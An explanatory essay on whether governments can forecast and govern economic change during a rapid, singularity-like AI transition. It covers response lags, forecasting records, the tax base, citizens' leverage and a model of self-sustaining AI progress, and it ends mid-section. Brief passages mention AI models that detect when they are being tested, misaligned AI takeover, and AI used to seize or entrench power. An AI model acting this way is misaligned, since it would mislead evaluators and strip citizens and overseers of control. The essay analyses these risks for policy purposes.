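# Can governments forecast and control economic change after a singularity-like AI transition?

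## What a singularity-like transition is and why it could weaken governments

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which technical progress speeds up beyond human control and changes civilization in ways nobody can predict. In most versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) becomes good enough at research to help build better AI, which then builds still better AI, and each round takes less time than the last. A singularity-like transition is a period in which AI-driven change accelerates so much that past trends no longer help predict what comes next. It might end in a singularity or level off.

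Governments rely heavily on past trends. Finance ministries project tax revenue from earlier growth, and legislators mostly write rules for products that already exist, a process that can take years. If the economy began to change much faster and in directions its past did not suggest, officials might learn what was happening too late, or learn in time but have no means of acting.

### Three claims in one word

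The best-known early argument for a singularity-like transition is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good (1965). Good imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, starting what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine before 2000, but he declined to guess what principles its successors would use, because other machines would devise them.

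Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combines three claims: machines will surpass people in intelligence, progress will then accelerate because the machines will be doing the research, and beyond some point the future will be unpredictable because "our models must be discarded".

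Accelerating technical progress and machines that surpass people need not occur together. Vinge quotes a recollection of the mathematician John von Neumann, who in the 1950s spoke of ever faster technical progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge took him to mean ordinary progress, without superhuman minds, and found that version too weak. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence, people would merely get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Machines might also surpass people without much acceleration, if each advance made the next one harder to find. Good's chain of improvements continues only if each one makes at least one more possible, on average, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't guarantee that.

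A transition could weaken governments even if it were milder than the one Vinge described. An abundance of new technology that nobody had properly absorbed would be enough to strain a tax system. Governments can manage fast change if they foresee it, because legislatures can pass laws in advance, and they can manage unforeseen change if it is slow, because officials have time to watch and react. Neither approach works when change is both fast and hard to foresee. The risk to governments therefore depends on acceleration and a mild form of unpredictability, in which forecasts are wrong by large factors but people can still understand the world. Whether a machine is more intelligent than every human matters indirectly, as a possible cause of the acceleration, though it is also a safety problem in its own right.

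This also makes the argument less dependent on dates, which helps because Good's deadline has already passed. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, and he repeated the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years.

### Why rules tend to come late

The Collingridge dilemma, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in a 1980 book, is that a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are unknown, and expensive to control later, when people know them. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains why. Young technologies are still changing, and their effects show only as people turn them into products, deploy them widely and build other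 things on top of them, so the process that reveals the effects also makes control expensive.

The pacing problem is the gap between how fast a technology changes and how fast law and institutions respond. Writers often mention it together with the Collingridge dilemma, but the two are different problems. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) cites Marchant and colleagues (2011) for the term and describes the gap as structural, arising from how legal institutions work. A faster legislature would narrow the gap, but speed alone would do little about the Collingridge dilemma, which can arise even with a slow technology, because legislators would still not know what to legislate. When change accelerates, the two problems make each other worse, because less time passes between when a technology's effects become visible and when it is too entrenched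 to change easily.

Two expert bodies restated the trap for AI in 2026, and both called it the "evidence dilemma". In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned that policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly established, put more emphasis on the danger of delay. It argued in its preliminary report that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to make the decision, and that mistakes with AI are not always reversible.

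The agreement between the two is weaker support than it looks, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs one body and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report as a source for the dilemma. Neither group measured how often governments have acted too early or too late. The panel does explain why evidence on AI is slow to arrive. Models may have memorized the answers to public tests, they score almost perfectly on a growing number of these tests, and some may detect when they are being tested. The panel also counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found that people rarely measure whether these instruments work. It still calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", and suggests harder tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release as ways to get evidence sooner.

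### Information, response time and leverage

To govern change, a government needs information about what is coming, a short enough response time, and leverage, meaning the practical power to make companies and other actors comply. These three requirements make it possible to compare cases as different as a budget forecast, a postponed law and a security breach.

Governments lack information about AI partly because developers control much of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that developers see far more of their own systems than anyone else does, and that government experts mainly receive the test results developers choose to share. Evidence about AI's economic effects is also unclear. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show effects near zero. The panel concludes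 that scientists cannot yet say with confidence whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up to gains for a whole economy.

The usual statistics also miss some changes entirely. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse where robots take over internal transport while people continue picking, packing and checking. Everyone still has a job, so employment figures stay the same, but the work has changed and wages or hours may follow.

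Response time is the time from a change in the world to a government measure that has an effect. Liu, who writes about robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, divides the delay into the time it takes for a change to become reliably visible, the time institutions take to act on it, and the time before support reaches the people it has hurt. He counts a new enforceable obligation, a formal review or a funded program as a response, but not a public statement or a preliminary consultation. A formal review is not yet a measure that has an effect, so response time in the full sense is longer. Liu concedes that data on the deployment of general-purpose robots are thin, so his scheme is more useful for measuring delay than for proving that the delay is growing.

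Governments' leverage over AI varies widely between countries. By the UN panel's figures, private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, with another 15% in China. Most governments therefore have no leading developer on their territory to inspect or fine. Concentration also gives a few governments unusual power, because a single supplier holds 80% or more of the world market at each of several steps in making advanced AI chips, and a state can regulate any such supplier it hosts. Governments can also lose leverage suddenly when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then copy them and nobody can withdraw the copies.

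Vinge doubted that governments would have any meaningful leverage. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a country which bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This argument assumes that rival states could neither agree on limits nor check one another's compliance, and Vinge gave no example of states that had tried. He thought people could still have some influence by setting the initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify.

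Information and response time can partly substitute for each other. A government that needs three years to act can still act in time if it sees the change coming three years ahead, and one that can act within a week has less need of forecasts. Neither can replace leverage, because even a timely and well-informed rule changes little if the companies it covers can ignore it.

### What happens during a 36-month delay

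If a quantity doubles every *d* months and a government takes *R* months (36, for example) to go from the first sign of change to a rule in force, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(*R*/*d*) in that time.

| Doubling time | Growth during a 36-month response | Response time that would hold growth to 2.8 times |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | about 2.8 times | 36 months |
| 12 months | 8 times | 18 months |
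| 6 months | 64 times | 9 months |

A law that arrives after 2.8-fold growth may still fit what it regulates, but one that arrives after 64-fold growth probably will not, particularly if it relies on a fixed number, such as a compute threshold (a legal line at a given amount of computation used to train a model). The last column shows the response time needed to keep up, which has to halve each time the doubling time halves.

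Foresight shortens the gap. With a doubling time of six months, officials who recognize the need for a rule 24 months in advance face a gap of only 12 months, during which the quantity grows 4-fold instead of 64-fold. But this works only if the forecast is good, and forecasts get worse as growth gets faster. If one analyst expects a doubling every six months and another every eight, they expect 16-fold and 8-fold growth after two years, and 4,096-fold and 512-fold growth after six. The ratio between their forecasts doubles every two years, reaching eight after six years. If they disagreed in the same proportion about something slower, with doubling times of 24 and 32 months, their six-year forecasts would be 8-fold and about 4.8-fold growth, close enough for a legislature to write one law that covers both.

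So fast growth alone produces much of the unpredictability that troubles a government, even if there is no point beyond which forecasting is impossible. The example also understates the problem by keeping the doubling time constant. If the first doubling took 12 months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit within 24 months, and a response that took 36 months would come after all of them. Mathematicians call the 24-month point, where the curve goes to infinity, a singularity. No physical process can follow the curve that far, but one might follow it for a while. We would need evidence, not just this arithmetic, to tell whether AI could do so without ever more researchers and chips.

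Some measures of AI grow at these speeds. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. In the UN panel's chart, that length doubled every 6.6 months at first and every 4.6 months from October 2024. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Over a 36-month response, task length would grow by a factor of about 44, 227 or 1,024 at those three rates.

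Such numbers measure the length of software tasks, not output or harm, so they should not be read as forecasts for the economy. Firms also need time to reorganize around a new tool. The UN panel notes that electricity reached factories decades before clear productivity gains appeared, because owners first had to redesign the factories around electric motors. How long a government has to prepare therefore depends on what it is trying to govern. A labor ministry may have years if adoption is slow, while an agency responsible for computer security faces a new capability almost as soon as someone has it.

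### Before, during and after

Past trends still guide forecasts reasonably well before a transition, but they fail during it. After the transition, growth has settled into a new pattern or changed the world beyond recognition. All the available evidence comes from before the transition or, at most, from its start.

People disagree about which of those it is. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of its foothills. Both men lead companies that build AI, and there is no agreed measurement that would settle the matter. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. If trends do break, statisticians may not be able to date the break until some years later, so a government that plans to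 change its policies once the transition begins may not know when to do so.

Failure before a transition is better evidence than success of how a government agency would perform during one. An agency that falls behind when the doubling time is 12 months would presumably fall further behind when it is three months, whereas keeping pace at 12 months does not show that an agency could keep pace at three. Even the inference from failure can be wrong, because governments sometimes act far more quickly in an emergency than in ordinary years, and officials may come to use AI to speed up their own work.

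Claims about the period after a transition rest only on argument. Vinge asked what would happen a month or two, or even a day or two, after the event. He said he had only analogies, and chose the rise of humankind.

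## A century of change in ten years: the argument from unequal speeds

Vinge worried about a change so sudden that no government could respond. A slower transition is a more useful test, because officials would have some time to act and might still fail. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe such a transition in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI will probably compress a hundred years of technical progress into ten or less, and that people will not deliberate ten times faster.

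### How AI research could outgrow human research

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort by the number of remote human researchers it would take to contribute as much. By their estimates from March 2025, the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold each year, while the computing hardware available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Developers could therefore run about 25 times as many equally capable models each year. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does a small share of the work. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total effort would grow at nearly the AI rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI is likely to reach that point within twenty years and could reach it well within ten.

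*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the growth rate of AI effort at about 600 times that of human effort, which is 2,400% a year divided by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of only about 80, since AI effort would double in under three months and human effort in nearly 18 years.

Progress grows more slowly than research effort, because discoveries get harder to find as a field matures and researchers who work in parallel often duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need roughly 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade as at the start. They round this up to 1,000, then multiply by ten because laboratories and experiments may slow research.

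| Ten years from the point where AI matches human researchers | Growth in research effort |
|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 600-fold |
| Needed after allowing for physical limits | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative projection | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive projection | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative projection assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI progress does not become self-sustaining. It still exceeds the requirement a thousandfold, so moderate errors in the growth rates would not invalidate the argument. The weak point is the tenfold allowance for physical limits, which is a guess. For example, if a drug trial takes two years and nothing can replace it, a million extra researchers will not shorten it.

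MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields. Mathematics, computer science and computational biology could advance quickly while particle physics and drug development lag. With so much labor available, researchers could also spend the equivalent of millions of working years designing the most informative experiments, and in some fields they could use simulations instead. This is a reasonable defense of the average, but it means that a "century" of progress could combine several hundred years' worth of mathematics with fifteen years' worth of medicine, which would look very little like the last century.

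### The twentieth century at ten times the speed

To show how fast this would be, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb follows about 200 days later. The Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, starts in October 1926, about three months before the attack on Hiroshima. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Governments found the United Nations, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union in less than eight months.

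In the compressed timeline, the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war in 1962, falls in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

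The replay is a poor forecast. As MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, if everything sped up equally, the same events would just happen faster. Diplomats, ships and letters set much of the pace of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, and faster research would not have sped them up. In a world where only technology accelerated, such a crisis might still last 13 days, but crises could come far more often and involve weapons that nobody had had time to understand. Their other thought experiment captures this mismatch better, because the century keeps its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

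Institutions also have fixed schedules. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule that the agency must announce such meetings 15 days ahead. The rule can explain only about half of the wait, but it shows that a deadline that is harmless in ordinary times can stay in force even during a pandemic. At ten times the normal speed of progress, a 36-month legislative response would span thirty years of technical change, as if a law proposed for the biplanes of 1925 took effect in 1955, when there were jet fighters and hydrogen bombs.

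### Why not leave the hard decisions to later AI?

If progress is that fast, highly capable AI will soon be available to help with the problems it causes. Perhaps governments need only ensure that AI is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. Aligned AI could then solve the other problems, and if badly misaligned AI takes over, no other preparation will matter.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this, agreeing that there is less point in searching for new drugs by hand today if AI will soon do it far better. But they think some decisions will have to be made before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and it would then also control the more capable AI that might have restored the balance of power. Treaties take years to negotiate, and whoever holds office when the fastest change begins may still hold it when that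 change ends.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of it. These options have the same expected value, so the deal appeals only to countries that dislike risk. Once one country has won, it has no reason to share, so something must hold it to its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard and suggest that AI might help, but then part of the solution would have to wait for the technology that the deal is supposed to precede.

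Tom Davidson argues for more waiting in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He says people will understand a gradual problem much better once it has begun, and can then use powerful AI to help them respond. He does not extend this argument to coups or AI takeover, because by the time those risks are apparent it may be too late. So whether a decision can wait depends mainly on whether people could still reverse a mistake.

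Acting early also faces the Collingridge dilemma. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that someone in 1925 who tried hard to predict the next century would have missed many of its main challenges. Their case is therefore stronger for preparations that would be useful in almost any future, such as letting civil servants who do sensitive work use the best AI models, than for detailed rules about technologies that do not exist yet.

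### Could slow institutions hold everything back?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organizational change will set the pace at which society can transform. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks.

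They also question whether AI can replace researchers yet. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If this gap persists, the number of models developers can run will overstate how much research those models do, and the 25-fold growth rate will apply to only some of the work.

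Economic evidence so far fits the slower view. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calls AI's economic effects disappointing outside narrow uses such as coding and telemarketing, even though the computing power devoted to frontier AI doubles every six months. It attributes this partly to slow adoption but still treats a massive transformation as possible soon. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Will Our Institutions Keep Up With AI?*, the economist Philippe Aghion estimated that AI could add about 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade, and he worried that institutions would adapt too slowly to achieve even that. However, he extrapolated from electricity and information technology, so his estimate can't show whether AI will break their pattern.

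*The Great Inflection?* (June 2023) is the fullest exchange on this question. In it, Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, debated what would happen if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the average rate of the past century, or about 20% a year, for a decade or more. Besiroglu put the chance at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%.

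In Clancy's simple model, technical progress requires many tasks, and inventors cannot skip any of them. If machines take over half the tasks and finish them instantly, the displaced workers can retrain and help with the rest, which people still have to do. Each remaining task then has twice as many people, so progress takes half the time. More generally, if machines do a share *a* of the tasks, progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). Fitting a century of progress into a decade would require machines to do 90% of the tasks, and somewhat more if discoveries keep getting harder.

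The model also explains why earlier automation did not cause explosive growth. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while every task becomes 1% harder, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2%. For growth to rise, automation has to accelerate or become complete. Clancy doubted that either would happen, because of "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops need time to grow, builders need planning permission, and some audiences want to watch a human perform. Where there is no bottleneck, the product becomes cheap and soon makes up only a small part of the economy.

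Besiroglu agreed that explosive growth most likely requires accelerating or complete automation, and he expected that to happen. Past machines each automated a small piece of production and forced firms to reorganize around them, whereas AI that can do anything a person can could take over many tasks at once. If people still did 25% of tasks, companies might need ten times as many digital workers to match the effect of doubling every human input, but they could build that many. They would also have the strongest incentive to automate whatever was holding production back. Engineers could test dozens of rocket designs at once instead of one a year.

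Clancy answered that incentives to automate had been rising for a century without speeding up growth, and he found many of these replies speculative. Neither man based his odds on a measurement, and by the end Besiroglu was willing to call any estimate from 25% to 75% balanced.

Clancy's forecast is about economic growth, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's is about technology, so both could be right. If the products of the fastest-moving industries become cheap and those industries shrink as a share of the economy, a country could go through enormous technical change while its growth statistics looked fairly ordinary. That would be easier for a finance ministry to manage than for a defense ministry.

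Bottlenecks do little to slow attacks on computers, because a criminal who uses AI needs no license and has no large organization to retrain. Slow institutions may therefore delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become more resilient to such harms and consider this the most neglected defense. Slower change would not necessarily be easy to forecast, either. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that by "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable.

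### Faster government without the people

Governments could use AI to speed up too. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems could analyze data around the clock and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. They also expect competition between states to push governments to use these systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse want agencies to remove obstacles to using AI now, although they still expect human thought and official calendars to limit how quickly governments can make good decisions.

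Kulveit and colleagues worry that much of this speed would come from taking people out of the process. A human official can refuse an order or use discretion in a hard case. If AI systems advise politicians on which laws to pass, then draft and interpret those laws, elected representatives may remain in charge mostly in name. Davidson thinks this is too gloomy. He argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that aligned AI might govern better, especially if every citizen had an AI to represent their political interests. His answer works only if the government's AI serves the public, because an AI that faithfully serves a ministry might instead help it resist voters.

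### Who needs the citizens?

Unequal speeds could leave governments too little time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues describe a separate threat, the loss of citizens' leverage over their governments, which could arise even if AI advanced gradually. They argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Labor has earned around 60% of US national income for over a century. If AI did most of the work, governments would depend less on their people.

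Government finances would probably suffer before that. According to Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, taxes on employment supplied just over 67% of US government revenue in 2024 and 46% in the United Kingdom. If revenue from these taxes halved and nothing replaced it, the US government would lose about a third of its income at a time when more people needed help. Korinek and Lockwood conclude in *The future of tax policy* (2026) that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labor.

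Taxing capital is harder, because owners can move it abroad. Dorrell also cites research at the International Monetary Fund on a 15% tax on capital income in the United Kingdom, in which households lost more than twice as much total income as the government collected. A state that depended on taxes from a few AI companies would have to bargain with the companies it was trying to regulate. Countries without a leading AI company might have little of this income to tax.

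Citizens could also lose bargaining power. American dockworkers in 2024 and Hollywood screenwriters in 2023 won limits on automation by going on strike. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, a 2026 forum post, points out that strikes get much of their force from the economic losses they cause. If production barely falls when people stop working, employers and governments can wait them out. AI could also reduce the number of soldiers and police officers whose refusal to obey might stop a ruler.

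Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on taxing their people. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing the units of text that AI models process, draws the same comparison and claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. The comparison is therefore better evidence that citizens may lose political power than that they will become poor. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

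The simplest objection is that people will still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans will keep the power to elect representatives and regulate AI, even if AI systems come to control much of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because a government that doesn't need its citizens loses less by ignoring them. Besiroglu added that AI could help suppress protests, and that the people who profit most from AI could shape its regulation. Clancy replied that this assumes AI will already have become very powerful, which was the point in dispute.

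Davidson objects that even if wages disappear, people will still own capital, and governments can tax whatever AI systems earn. He thinks power is much more likely to concentrate among a few people than for everyone to lose it. He puts the chance that all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI at about a tenth of the chance that extreme concentration of power or misaligned AI causes the damage. This is a serious challenge to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control, but most citizens should find little reassurance in it. Property and taxes depend on a state to enforce them, and Davidson accepts that the state may have less reason to care about people whose labor it no longer needs.

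*Position* therefore urges governments to pass AI taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, argues that the danger to the tax base is overstated and advises against changing the base on the assumption that labor income will fall. Waiting avoids a new tax that may turn out to be unnecessary. But if labor income does collapse, legislators will have to rewrite the tax system when the workers who most need the change have the least power to demand it.

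## Forecasts of AI progress and a test for self-sustaining acceleration

A government that delays a new tax or rule is relying on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. Since early 2025, people who published such forecasts have mostly underestimated AI's abilities, though they have done well on growth and jobs. Many of them extended a past trend. Another approach is to ask whether AI now speeds up its own development enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips.

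### Eighteen months of predictions

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) checked his and other people's forecasts against progress up to October 2026. It compared forecasts from AI experts, the heads of AI companies, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and the company heads were slightly too optimistic. When a company head promised something in six months, expecting it in six to eighteen months would have been fairly accurate.

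The misses were often large. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July. Most forecasters thought it would take until the end of 2026 for AI to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time, but it reached that level in April.

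The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose numbers about halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated small gains. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% looks minor but is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

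The economic forecasts held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. This should reassure a finance ministry only a little, because forecasters can correctly predict no large effect for years and still miss the year when one arrives.

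### What a scorecard can show about skill

Mathematics scores, programming scores and revenue all rose because the same few models got better. Most of the misses could therefore have come from one surprise, that the faster trend lasted. Counting each miss as separate evidence against the forecasters would exaggerate how badly they did and give too much credit to anyone who expects fast progress in everything. If AI progress had stalled in 2025, the company heads might have ranked last in the same comparison.

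Company heads also had advantages that have little to do with forecasting skill. They could see unreleased models, and they partly decided how fast AI development went. They still have a financial reason to sound optimistic, so a good record over 18 months doesn't make their next prediction reliable.

Ranges matter too, because a median forecast should turn out too low half the time. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell inside his range. If those were 80% ranges, a perfectly calibrated forecaster with five independent questions would get three or fewer inside the range about a quarter of the time.

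The verdict on a forecast can also change within the year. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called such forecasts much too conservative, because METR had already measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The two sets of tasks are not strictly comparable, but the January forecast looks good on these numbers.

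Imprecise measurement is part of the trouble. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the times for the rest. The trend also shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks. A forecast's accuracy on the benchmark may therefore differ from its accuracy about AI itself.

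### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. The group also publishes regular updates, so outsiders can see how its views change.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) gave earlier dates than before for the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had assumed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) reported that the three forecasters' dates had hardly changed and that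 they felt somewhat more confident.

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given only even odds that such an AI would arrive before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

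The main reason was a report that METR had released five days earlier. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

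Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of their model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up this year, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times.

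To produce new dates, AI Futures kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold figure. In the median remaining run, the superhuman AI researcher arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Filtering the runs fits the model to the newest figure but doesn't explain why the model was wrong, and AI Futures says it reached no strong conclusions about that. The methods also share inputs, including METR's estimate and Anthropic's reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

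METR's estimate is uncertain. The doubling is based largely on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found scores on this index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

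METR had evidence beyond benchmark scores, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR has seen the redacted evidence, so its judgment deserves some weight, but a finance ministry could not check it.

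The forecast for 2027 may never be properly tested either. On December 1, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) listed a news report that Anthropic was delaying its next training run and imposing a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If companies do slow down, the condition attached to the November forecast will not be met, and nobody will know whether the dates were right.

### The loop from algorithms to capabilities and back

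Extending a trend is little help in predicting whether it will bend. To predict that, we need to know how strongly AI progress feeds back into itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) derives a condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

They find "recursive self-improvement" too vague to test, because almost any technology helps improve itself, as when engineers use computers to design computers. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Even fully automated research would not guarantee such acceleration if discoveries kept getting harder to find.

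Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries to researchers is 0.5.

The model follows three quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, *A*, measures how little computation developers need to train a model of a given ability. The computation needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, has fallen by a factor of 700, so by that measure *A* has risen 700-fold. Capabilities, *C*, are what the resulting models can do. The third quantity, written *Ȧ*, is the speed at which researchers improve *A*. The loop runs as follows:

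better algorithms (*A*) → more capable AI (*C*) → faster improvement (*Ȧ*) → better algorithms (*A*)

To find the strength of the loop, multiply the elasticity of *C* to *A* by the elasticity of *Ȧ* to *C*. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, by making them easier or harder to find, so there is another elasticity to add:

total elasticity = (direct effect of *A* on *Ȧ*) + (effect of *A* on *C*) × (effect of *C* on *Ȧ*)

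As a hypothetical example, suppose the direct effect is 0.5, a 1% rise in efficiency makes AI 2% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.2%. The total is 0.5 + 2 × 0.2 = 0.9. If AI becomes a better researcher, so that a 1% rise in capability speeds up research by 0.3%, the total becomes 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.1.

That small change takes the total past one, the point above which growth in *A* speeds up as *A* rises. The growth rate of *A* is *Ȧ* divided by *A*, so when *A* rises by 1%, the growth rate goes up only if *Ȧ* rises by more than 1%.

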